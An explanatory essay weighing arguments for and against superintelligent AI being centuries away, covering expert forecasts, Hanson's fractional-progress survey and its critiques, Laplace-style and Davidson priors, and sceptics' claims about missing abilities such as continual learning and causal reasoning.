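# Is superintelligent AI centuries away? The arguments for and against

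## What is being dated, and who has said centuries

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it as of December 2026, and people who study the field disagree widely about when anyone will. Some think it could come within a year or two. Others have estimated that even machines that only match people are a century or several centuries away. Much of this disagreement is real, but some of it arises because people use the same name for different events, or reduce a wide range of possible dates to one number.

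### The milestones

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a paper on a survey of experts, quotes the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The definition doesn't specify how far a machine must surpass people. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, has a much more demanding standard. It requires a superintelligence, at a minimum, to reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A machine that only matches human experts at everything would not meet that standard.

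Human-level AI, or artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that can do virtually every cognitive task about as well as people. Genewein and colleagues mean the median person, while other forecasters mean a strong professional, a higher standard that AI would meet later.

Surveys of AI researchers use two further terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to set aside tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service, and to think about feasibility, not adoption. Read literally, "every task" includes wiring a house as well as proving a theorem. Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point when machines could do every occupation better and more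 cheaply than people. The dates by which respondents gave HLMI and FAOL a 50% chance of arriving were about 70 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks and the two ought to arrive close together.

Most claims of "centuries" are about human-level AI, so using one to date superintelligence also requires an estimate of the time between the two. Forecasters call this period the takeoff. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, argues that most of today's disagreement about AI risk stems from disagreement about how long the takeoff will last. On the fast view, AI that can do all AI research improves itself far beyond human ability within months. On a slower view, this self-improvement also requires automated factories and chip plants, and takes years. Many sceptics expect no takeoff.

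The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed were in between. Their median answer was a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after HLMI, and a 60% chance after thirty years. Someone who accepts those odds and expects HLMI in 2200 should think superintelligence more likely than not by 2230, so the extra step adds little to the wait. The step matters much more for someone who expects human-level AI in 2030 but no takeoff, who can consistently hold that superintelligence is centuries away. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe now hold a similar view, expecting AGI soon and a transformed world much later.

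### A timeline is a spread of dates

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches some stated milestone. The median is the year by which the chance reaches 50%. The mean is the average of the possible dates, weighted by probability. A few very late dates can pull the mean far past the median, and if the forecaster thinks the milestone may never come, there is no finite mean. The yearly chance is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived already.

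If a forecaster gives human-level AI the same chance of arriving every year, and their median is 30 years away, that chance is 2.3% a year. The mean wait is then 43 years, and the chance of waiting more than 200 years is only 1%.

Another forecaster is unsure whether present methods can produce superintelligence at all. She gives a 75% chance that they can, in which case success has a 3.6% chance each year, and a 25% chance that some deep obstacle will delay it for more than two centuries. Her median is still 30 years, but her chance of a wait beyond 200 years is now 25%. If the wait with the obstacle averages 400 years, her mean is about 120 years. Her yearly chance of success falls from 2.7% at the start to 1.8% after 30 years without success and under 0.3% after 100, because each year of failure makes the obstacle more likely to be there. "A median of 30 years" and "a fair chance of more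 than 200 years" both accurately describe what she believes, so two people who each quote one could argue without actually disagreeing.

Real forecasts have this lopsided shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord forecasts when transformative AI will arrive, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038. His 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, with a 10% chance that it takes more than a century. Ord also discusses a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the best-known advocates of short timelines, for AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The most likely year in that forecast was 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance of arrival after 2050.

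*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that researchers build such curves by fitting a continuous distribution to the few pairs of year and probability that each respondent supplies, then combining the distributions. The wording of a question can obscure the tail. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median date of 2050 if that happens. Because the date is conditional, the overall chance by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. The panel's other figures put the year of even odds between 2050 and 2065. The remaining 20% of the probability is for the next century or never.

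### Who has said centuries

The most quoted late date is 2200, which the roboticist Rodney Brooks gave in *Architects of Intelligence*, a 2018 book of interviews by the writer Martin Ford. Ford asked each person for the date by which there would be at least a 50% chance of human-level AI, and he calls the result a "very informal survey". Five people declined to guess, and most of the other 18 answered anonymously. The two who went on record gave the earliest and latest dates, with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil choosing 2029 and Brooks 2200. The mean of the 18 guesses is 2099.

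That mean is an average of people's medians, so it doesn't show how much probability any of them put on 2300. The latest date in the sample was 182 years off, so nobody Ford interviewed gave a 50% date two centuries away. Brooks also made a nearer-term prediction that people will soon be able to check. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence*, he called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and expected machines in 2029 to be about as smart as a mouse.

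Brooks had gone further a year earlier. For IEEE Spectrum's *Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner* (2017), the editors asked a group of technologists when computers would be as capable as the brain. Brooks instead asked when machines would be "recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans", and answered "well over 100 years" and "maybe many hundred". Because he added consciousness, a machine could outdo every scientist alive and still fail his test if people did not recognise it as conscious. The economist Robin Hanson did answer the original question, estimating two to four centuries unless someone first learns to emulate a brain in software. Most of the other estimates were much shorter. Kurzweil again said 2029, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of current methods, thought fluent reading and reasoning would take 20 to 50 years. Bostrom found "a small number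 of decades" credible, with great uncertainty in both directions.

The linguist Noam Chomsky said "we're eons away" in an interview reported in October 2013 by 33rd Square's *Noam Chomsky Calls The Singularity Science Fiction* (2013). The fuller quotation at Singularity Weblog, whose host conducted the interview, shows that he meant eons away from "a theory of being smart". He treated a program as a theory, to be judged by whether it yields insight, and found that existing programs yielded none. The remark doesn't forecast when machines will be capable, because engineers might build a machine that outperforms everyone and still have no such theory. Ten years later he did write about machines, in an essay with two co-authors. As Fortune (2023) summarised it, AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence was still far away, but he gave no number.

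Fewer dated forecasts support the case for centuries than people might expect. Brooks and Hanson gave figures, but both were for human-level machines rather than superintelligence. This doesn't make the arguments for a long wait weak, but they can't rely on the agreement of a large number of experts.

### How the debate has moved

Cotra recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy and former OpenAI board member, gives a similar account in *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025). She puts the range among industry leaders and traditional sceptics at three to twenty years. Before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, she writes, a "short" timeline meant a real chance of very advanced AI within 10 or 20 years, and people with "long" timelines replied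 that there was no sign of it in the next 30. She mentions a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to justify a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Ord's example of someone with a long timeline today is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

One reader of Toner's essay objected that timelines had shortened mainly among people in tech circles. The reader described a room full of computational physicists who laughed out loud when someone asked whether AI could soon do their jobs. One answered "not in our lifetimes". The objection is a fair caution about whose opinions changed, but it isn't evidence about who is right.

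The event being forecast has changed along with the date. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who talk about timelines now usually mean the time until some form of superintelligence. At the short end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35–65% chance in their November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Mowshowitz thinks superintelligence in 2027 is a realistic possibility but warns against treating it as the baseline.

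Forecasts like these rely on a few measured quantities. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system. Effective compute adjusts that number for better algorithms, which achieve more with the same operations. Genewein and colleagues estimate that it grows about tenfold a year. A scaling law is a measured pattern in how a model's prediction error falls as compute, data and model size grow. Such laws have predicted well over limited ranges, but researchers have found cases where the simple ones fail.

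The fourth quantity, the time horizon, comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed at a given rate, usually half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours on software tasks, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, for a model released two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the tenfold jump from 3 minutes to 30 much easier for AI than the tenfold jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so equal multiples on this scale are not equal steps in difficulty.

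As of December 2026, AI systems do work that many of the people in Ford's book would have placed decades away. Genewein and colleagues list proofs of open problems in mathematics, the transfer of a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and the discovery of nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, with many of the steps done without human help. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026), finds that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. AI systems are weaker at work that calls for judgment. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tried six models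 on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. Those who expect a long wait can point to the slow pace of the field's first decades, to scientific ideas they think are still missing, or to arguments that human-level AI is intractable or impossible. Those who expect a short wait extrapolate the growth in compute and measured ability. The two sides disagree about how much of the supposed gap this year's results have closed, what happens if compute stops growing, whether AI can speed up its own development, and how far to trust anyone's forecast.

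## The argument from the pace of past progress

Robin Hanson's estimate of two to four centuries is the most carefully argued of the long forecasts, and it rests on a question he put to other researchers. He worked on AI at Lockheed and NASA from 1985 to 1993, before he turned to economics. In August 2012 he went to a conference on reasoning under uncertainty, his old speciality, and compared what he saw with what he remembered. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in 20 years, with no noticeable acceleration. The most impressive demonstration he saw at the conference was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences true and 8% relevant to the main event in the video.

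Hanson asked a few other people who had spent 20 years in the field, and they roughly agreed. If the field covers 10% of the distance in 20 years, the whole distance takes 200 years. If it covers 5%, the whole distance takes 400. Hanson called this an outside view, a forecast based on the record of similar cases rather than the details of the case at hand. He concluded that there was probably at least a century to go at current rates of progress, and "maybe a great many centuries".

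Over the next five years he asked researchers he met at talks and workshops the same question. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, collects the answers on its page *Hanson AI Expert Survey*. The last column below adds the time left if each subfield keeps its average pace.

| Subfield | Researcher and year | Distance covered in 20 years | Change of pace | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
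| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | under 0.5% | not given | over 3,980 |
| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | under 1% | faster | over 1,980 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | under 1% | not given | over 1,980 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | none | 380 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | slower | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | faster | 380 |
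| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | faster | 380 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | none | 180 |
| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | slower | 180 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | faster | 180 |
| Language | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | not given | 80 |
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | already at human level | not given | 0 |

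Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier. Otherwise the answers would overstate progress, since people looking back can define a field by whatever happened to work.

The row that matters most depends on how many of these abilities a human-level machine needs. In his book *The Age of Em*, Hanson argued that it needs most of them, so it should arrive later than the middle answer implies. If one indispensable subfield moves at the speed Husfeldt reported, the wait is about four thousand years. A machine would arrive much sooner if it could do without the slow subfields or learn them with the methods that worked in the fast ones, but the survey doesn't show which of these cases is right.

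The evidence for steady progress also weakened as more people answered. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* counts nine people who gave a view on the pace, of whom three saw no change, two saw a slowdown and four saw an acceleration. All four who saw an acceleration answered in 2014 or later, and three of them dated it to the previous two to five years. In those years, neural networks trained on large datasets became the dominant approach to image and speech recognition.

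### Why Hanson expects no early surprise

A mean wait of two centuries could still leave a worrying chance of success next year. If everything depended on one discovery that might come at any time, the chance would be 1 in 200 every year. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson called that too high because innovation is rarely "lumpy", meaning that most of it comes in many small pieces and little in big ones.

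The chance that human-level AI arrives early depends heavily on how many steps it takes. Suppose it takes N equally hard steps, one after another, each arriving at random, and the average total is 200 years. The standard deviation of the total is then 200/√N years. With one step, the chance of finishing within 20 years is about 10%. With four steps, it is under 0.1%. With a hundred steps, arrival within the first century is practically impossible. The standard deviation is then 20 years, which fits Hanson's remark that steady progress would take about 10% more or less time than expected.

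Hanson's evidence comes from innovation in general. Citations, a rough measure of how much each research paper mattered, follow nearly the same distribution in every discipline, and the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of the total. The performance of the best locomotives has risen fairly smoothly since about 1800. Big ideas usually need many small ones before they work. Hanson accepted that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, was an unusually large single advance, but he thought computer science had produced advances of that size before. He also thinks of intelligence as a large set of tools, each useful for a limited range of tasks, so that no one discovery could supply most of it.

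The citation evidence is weaker than it looks. Hanson conceded that citations might depend on an advance's rank within its field rather than its size, in which case every field would show the same curve however lumpy its progress. Small steps can also add up to a sudden result. One reader of his blog pointed out that the many improvements leading up to the first atomic bomb added nothing to the yield until together they produced 22 kilotons. Hanson himself gave a similar account of human origins, telling AI Impacts that modest improvements in observation, imitation and motor control probably carried our ancestors past a threshold, after which culture could accumulate and humans advanced rapidly.

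On the kit of tools, Hanson's 2019 post *How Lumpy AI Services?* quotes a critic, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah. Shah argued from deep learning that a system trained end to end, from raw input to final output, beats one that people assemble from designed parts, as had happened in vision and then in language. Hanson answered that even the best such systems have a lot of internal structure, and that broader ones will need more. He may well be right, but if training finds the small tools by itself, people no longer have to invent them one at a time, and we can't estimate how many years remain from the number of tools.

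Steady progress can still be fast. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) disputes the idea, which it traces to work by METR, that language models can go from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years. If abilities rise more evenly than that, Hanson is right that progress doesn't come in lumps, but the rise may still be steep. His narrow spread of dates also assumes that somebody knows the average. The answers in his own survey run from 80 years to nearly 4,000, and dividing the work into smaller steps doesn't narrow that range.

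### Past booms and inconsistent experts

Hanson also thinks the current interest in AI resembles earlier booms, which he places in the 1930s, the 1960s and 70s, and the 1990s. In each of them, people pointed to machines doing things no machine had done before. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he recalls reading about such demonstrations in 1983, as a 25-year-old physics student. He decided that machines must be close to outthinking people, quit his course and headed for Silicon Valley. He was "quite wrong", he writes, and such demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950.

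Earlier AI booms also began with impressive demonstrations and ended in disappointment. This is a good reason to give little weight to a demonstration alone. It's a weaker reason to expect the current boom to fail, because a boom that succeeded would begin with impressive demonstrations too. Better evidence would be results on tests whose pass mark was set beforehand, or work that somebody would pay for. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), a review of the year's evidence by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, examines whether this is another cycle of hype and finds that several of the main debates remain unsettled.

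When asked directly, AI researchers say human-level AI is 40 or 50 years away. Hanson told AI Impacts that their answers are inconsistent, since they give much later dates when the question is about people losing their jobs. (The gap between the survey dates for HLMI and FAOL shows the same inconsistency.) He explains this with construal-level theory, a body of psychology on how people think about near and distant things. It holds that people apply simple theories to distant things with too much confidence, but notice the messy details of near things. A researcher who has worked on the same hard problems for 20 years is very aware of what remains unsolved, so Hanson trusts that person's percentage estimate of past progress more than their predicted date. He added that the projection works only while the problems, tools, people and incentives stay roughly the same.

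### The same question with other samples

AI Impacts repeated the calculation with a much larger group. Its 2016 survey asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their subfield and what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the subfield had covered in that time. AI Impacts then extrapolated as Hanson had, and assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human-level performance.

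| Sample | Number of answers | Median wait from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's survey, 2012–2017 | about 15 | 372 years |
| 2016 survey, everyone | 107 | 36 years |
| At least 20 years in the subfield | 8 | 142 years |
| At least 10 years in the subfield | 38 | 86 years |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 years |
| "Subfield" was machine learning or deep learning as a whole | 69 | 32 years |
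| Narrow subfields | 70 | 44 years |

The same method gives anything from 24 to 372 years, depending on whom you ask. Hanson suggested to AI Impacts that experience might explain the gap, because he had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. Experience explains part of it, since the answers of the most experienced researchers in the 2016 survey imply a much longer wait. But there were only eight of them, and their median is still less than half of his. The subfields also differ. The 2016 survey went only to machine-learning researchers, so it missed areas that might turn out to matter, such as analogical reasoning and knowledge representation.

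Veterans may imply longer waits because newcomers overrate what they have seen, or because most of the progress is recent. The second explanation fits the finding that 67% of respondents saw an acceleration. Suppose a field stood still for 15 years and then covered 10% of the distance in five. Someone who worked in it for all 20 years would report 10% in 20 years, which implies 180 more. Someone who joined for the last five would report 10% in five years, which implies 45 more. Both reports are accurate, but the newcomer's number is the better forecast if the recent pace lasts, and the veteran's is better if it was a spurt.

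Respondents to the 2016 survey also directly estimated the date with a 50% chance of HLMI, and their median answer was 2056, the same date the fractions imply. The sample as a whole doesn't show the conflict Hanson saw between near and distant questions.

### What "ten percent of the way" means

The most damaging reply to the 372-year estimate comes from Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, whose argument Mark Xu wrote up. It starts with the example of one dollar in an account that grows by 10% a year. The account reaches $10 billion after about 242 years, but it takes about 217 of those years to reach $1 billion, a tenth of that amount.

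If you count dollars, the account is a tenth of the way to $10 billion when it reaches $1 billion, after 217 years. Hanson's method multiplies that by ten and forecasts a total of about 2,170 years, which is nine times too long, because the last nine billion dollars arrive in only 24 years. If you count tenfold increases instead, the account needs ten of them, so it is a tenth of the way at $10, after 24 years. Multiplying by ten then gives the right answer, about 240 years. The logarithmic measure works and the linear one fails because the account grows by multiplication.

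The inputs to AI research have grown exponentially. In the 20 years before Hanson's survey, the compute available for AI rose about a thousandfold. Anyone who projects that another 20 years of the same growth will bring AI another 5–10% of the way to human-level ability is implicitly assuming that each 5–10% requires another thousandfold increase in compute.

Shulman and Xu calculated how much computing power could grow over 372 years. World output growing at 3.5% a year would multiply the money available by about 10⁵. The price of computation has fallen tenfold every 7.7 years, and if that continued, each dollar would buy about 10⁴⁸ times more. Together they give 10⁵³ times more compute. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 took about 10²³ operations to train, so the largest training run in the 2390s would take 10⁷⁶. That is vastly more computation than evolution needed to produce human brains.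 It is also more than all the sunlight that has ever reached the Earth could power, given the minimum energy that physics requires for each irreversible operation.

The calculation is a reductio: evolution produced human intelligence with far less compute, so either the percentages are wrong or equal percentages don't require equal multiples of compute. Shulman and Xu think people intuitively place most of the progress in the final stage. They point to chimpanzees, which appeared after more than 99% of evolution's time and 90% of the growth in brain size. Yet few people would rate an AI with a chimpanzee's abilities as 90% of the way to a human. A field can therefore seem to have barely started when it has already used most of the input it needs.

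The obvious reply is that compute was never the bottleneck. If researchers lack some essential idea, a machine of any size will fail, and the percentages might measure progress on ideas. This position is coherent, and many sceptics hold it, but it fits badly with Hanson's other views. He has suggested that algorithms improve largely because better hardware lets people explore more ideas, and he has measured the remaining distance in doublings of the world economy as well as in years. On that view, faster growth in inputs should bring the date forward.

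The reductio doesn't establish the shorter figures either. Even the 142-year figure from the veterans in 2016 would imply a training run of about 10⁴³ operations, on the scale of all of evolution. The estimates of 32 and 36 years avoid such numbers only if spending on AI stops growing as it did in the 2010s, and that growth can't last three decades. If inputs grow more slowly, yearly progress should slow too, unless the last part of the distance requires as little input as Shulman and Xu suspect.

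### How the surveyed subfields stand now

Some of Hanson's answers are now old enough to check. Cardie's 20% for language implied human-level ability around 2093, and Kautz's 10% implied the 2190s. Language models in 2026 translate, summarise, answer questions and write at least as well as most people on most such tasks. The projection was too late by most of a century for this subfield, which is the largest and most commercially important in the list.

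Analogical reasoning was projected to need another 380 years. The best-known test in Mitchell's research uses strings of letters: if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to? About a decade after her answer, one of Hanson's critics gave a language model of the day ten of these puzzles, chosen at random, and it got nine right. Letter puzzles are a small part of analogy, and solving them doesn't prove that a model reasons the way people do. But the subfield had been working on these puzzles, and Hanson had asked for progress to be judged by what a subfield works on.

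Robotics remains a much better reason to expect slow progress, since robot hands are still clumsy next to human ones in an unfamiliar kitchen. Other rows are hard to score. It isn't clear what human-level "knowledge representation" would be, and Meese studies human vision, so his 5% may be about understanding the brain.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Tabarrok 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the same unevenness in his own life. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. He also asks whether his younger self, shown a few weeks of 2026 news 20 years early, would have called it the start of an AI takeoff, and he answers "yes, absolutely". This test is close to Hanson's rule of judging a field by the standards of 20 years earlier, but Aaronson reaches the opposite conclusion. His answer is one person's judgment,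 though, and AI has advanced fastest in the kind of work a theorist does.

The projections for language failed mostly because they assumed that the conditions behind past progress would last. Within a few years of the survey, one general method, large neural networks trained on huge amounts of data, advanced several subfields at once. Hanson's condition about similar tools and incentives covers this case. It also means that the survey is now of little use for any subfield where those networks work well.

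Hanson's estimate has come down somewhat. When GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E were in the news, he gave a median date of roughly 2150 for human-level AI, with wide uncertainty. He was "pretty sure" that it would not arrive within 30 years, and was happy to bet on it. He still expects the world economy to double every few months once human-level AI does arrive.

By then he was relying on a different measure, the share of the world's pay that goes to AI. Human workers earn far more than machines, machines earn more than computers, and computers earn more than AI. The AI share had long been very low and was rising very slowly. This measure has an advantage over demonstrations, since people rarely keep paying for something that doesn't work. But it measures use, which can trail ability by years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?*, from November 2026, argues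 that AI is set to take over many tasks within jobs but perhaps not the jobs themselves. The bank-account problem also applies, since a share of 0.1% that doubles every two years still looks negligible after six years, at 0.8%, and passes half after 18.

### Laplace's rule

All these estimates depend on somebody's sense of how far there is to go. We can also take a cruder outside view and estimate the chance of reaching human-level AI in the next year, or the next hundred years, from the track record alone. Researchers have pursued it since the Dartmouth workshop of 1956 and have not achieved it in 70 years.

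The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the standard answer in the eighteenth century. Suppose success has the same chance p every year, and that at the start you consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally plausible. The chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, and its average over all values of p is 1/(n + 1). To get the chance of m more failures after 70, divide the average for 70 + m years by the average for 70:

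P(no success in the next m years) = 71 / (71 + m)

The chance of success in the coming year is then 1 in 72, or 1.4%. Over ten years it is 12%. The median wait is 71 years, or until 2097, but there is a 26% chance of waiting more than 200 years and a 10% chance of waiting more than 639. The mean wait is infinite because the probability of very long waits falls too slowly for the average to converge. This distribution gives some support both to the claim that success is centuries away and to preparing for it in the next decade.

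This estimate deserves only limited weight. Applied in 1956, before any failures, the same rule gives a 50% chance of human-level AI within a year and 91% within ten. Hardly any other research project that ambitious has deserved such odds. The answer also depends almost entirely on the starting year, since the median wait is always one year more than the number of failed years. Starting in 2012, on the theory that earlier computers were too weak for the attempts to count, lowers the median from 71 years to 15.

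### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Tom Davidson, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to fix these faults in a 2021 report on what he called "semi-informative priors". These are forecasts of what you should believe before looking at how capable AI has become, based on a few general facts about AI research, such as when it began and how fast its inputs grow.

Davidson first dropped the assumption that every value of p is equally plausible at the start. He chose a chance of success on the first trial, f, by looking at how often other ambitious research efforts reach their goals. A simple version of the new formula, for n failures so far, is

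P(no success in the next m trials) = (1/f − 1 + n) / (1/f − 1 + n + m)

With f = 1/2, this is Laplace's rule. Davidson's central value for f was about 1/300 per calendar year. After 70 years without success, that gives a 2.6% chance of success over the next ten years and a median wait of 369 years. The median is close to the 372 years from Hanson's survey only by coincidence, but the calculation shows that a reasonable person who knew only how many years had passed without success could expect human-level AI to take centuries.

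Calendar years are a poor measure of attempts, however, because the field did far more work in 2026 than in 1966, with many more researchers and vastly more compute. So Davidson also defined trials by research inputs. Each fixed percentage increase in the total research done so far, or in the compute used for the largest systems, counts as another chance to succeed. When inputs grow quickly, a single year contains many trials.

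As a simplified example, suppose each tenfold increase in the compute of the largest training run is one trial, and there have been 20 since 1956, all failures. Laplace's rule then gives a chance of 21/(21 + k) that the next k trials also fail. If a tenfold increase now takes two years, the next decade contains five trials and the chance of at least one success is 19%, compared with 12% if each year counts as a trial. If compute grew only as fast as its price has historically fallen, tenfold every 7.7 years, the decade would contain 1.3 trials and the chance would be about 6%. If compute stopped growing, there would be no further trials of this kind.

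Davidson combined several ways of counting trials, with different starting dates and chances of success on the first trial. His central estimates were an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with anything from 1% to 18% reasonable, and only a 20% chance by 2100. Counting inputs instead of years made AGI considerably more likely in the near future, but still left most of the probability after 2100.

These figures are meant as a starting point, and how far to adjust them depends on how one judges AI's actual abilities. Someone who starts with an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, then sees evidence they consider ten times as likely if AGI arrives by that date as if it doesn't, should raise their estimate to about 47%. If they consider the evidence only twice as likely, the estimate should rise to about 15%.

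## The argument that scientific insights are missing

Many sceptics think present methods lack abilities that more compute won't supply, and that progress depends on ideas nobody has had yet. They therefore disagree with Davidson, who counted increases in compute as attempts at human-level AI on the assumption that a larger computer gives researchers another real chance.

Unlike Hanson's estimate, this argument depends on the details of how AI systems work. AI Impacts keeps a list of such arguments, which excludes claims that people have overstated recent progress. Those claims may be true, but they only weaken a case for optimism and don't identify anything that present methods can't do. AI Impacts also notes that the arguments may overlap, since several apparent gaps could be instances of one more general problem.

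Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, offers a general version of this argument. He argues that today's models carry "anthropogenic debt", meaning that people do most of the work by choosing the problem, giving it a clear structure, designing the model and supplying the data. The model only has to do a simple computation, such as adjusting its internal numbers step by step to reduce its error. Roitblat concludes that such a system can't have the autonomy that general intelligence requires. He is right about how developers set up training, but it doesn't follow that the trained system can't frame problems for itself. Human learning is a product of evolution, and people still choose their own problems. Sceptics therefore need to name specific abilities that training doesn't produce, and they have proposed several.

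### Learning continually and from few examples

A language model learns during training, when an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers then usually freeze the weights, so the model can use the text it is given but retains nothing once that text is gone. By contrast, a person in a new job is still getting better at it after six months.

AI100, Stanford University's long-running study of AI, describes continual learning as learning from a sequence of tasks, each of which the system sees only once. The system has to use what it learned from earlier tasks and retain it while learning later ones. This is hard because the tasks share weights. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0. The first task requires a + b = 2, and training moves the weights to a = 1 and b = 1. The second task requires a = 0, so training lowers a to 0 and leaves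 b at 1. The model now fails the first task, because a + b = 1. Training on both tasks together would find a = 0 and b = 2, which satisfies both. Developers can avoid the forgetting by mixing old data with new, but doing this every time a model had to learn a fact would be very expensive.

In 2018, Rodney Brooks predicted that conversational systems with long-term context would be in use by 2025. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) admits that he was too optimistic. He thinks language models will need some form of episodic memory (a record of particular events) and probably continuous updating of the model itself.

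*Continual Learning*, a 2025 essay, calls continual learning the missing piece of AGI. It uses a definition of AGI that compares AI with the range of human cognitive skills psychologists have measured, and it puts progress on long-term memory storage at zero. The essay concludes that nobody can predict when AGI will arrive. If that is right, it weakens a forecast of 2300 as much as one of 2030, because there is no trend to project.

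People also learn from far fewer examples than AI models do. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours of practice. The usual reply is that a trained language model can also pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, as OpenAI showed with GPT-3 in 2020. Training took an enormous amount of text, but a teenager also brings 17 years of experience to the first driving lesson. This reply is good for tasks that resemble something in the training data, but it doesn't address memory, because the model loses the new skill once the prompt is gone unless somebody stores it.

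### Causes and the physical world

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on probability and causation, has argued that a system that learns only from data can't answer questions about cause and effect. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, he describes a ladder with three rungs. A learner on the first rung sees which things go together, one on the second can predict what would happen if somebody intervened, and one on the third can reason about what would have happened if the past had been different. Pearl placed the machine learning of the time on the first rung.

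A hospital's records show the difference. Suppose 100 patients are severely ill and 100 mildly ill, and doctors give a drug mostly to the severe cases:

| | Patients given the drug | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 80 of 100 | 40% | 30% |
| Mild cases | 20 of 100 | 90% | 80% |
| Everyone | 100 of 200 | 50% | 70% |

The patients who took the drug recovered less often, although it helps both groups. To predict the effect of giving it to everyone, you have to weight each group by its share of all patients:

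P(recovery if everyone takes the drug) = 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 90% = 65%

If nobody takes the drug, the figure is 55%, so the drug adds ten points. But this calculation is correct only if severity affects who gets the drug and the drug doesn't affect severity. The same numbers could also come from a drug that changes severity, and then the calculation would be wrong. Even a million more records of the same kind wouldn't settle which is true.

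The argument is weaker for language models. Pearl acknowledged in a 2023 interview that the people who write their training text already have causal models of the world and describe them, so a language model can pick up causal knowledge second-hand. A system can also intervene for itself, for example by changing a line of code and running the program again. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, takes a similar view of robots in its report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). It concludes that a system that only watches usually learns correlations, while one that acts can test and revise causal models. It adds that having a body is enough for this but not strictly necessary.

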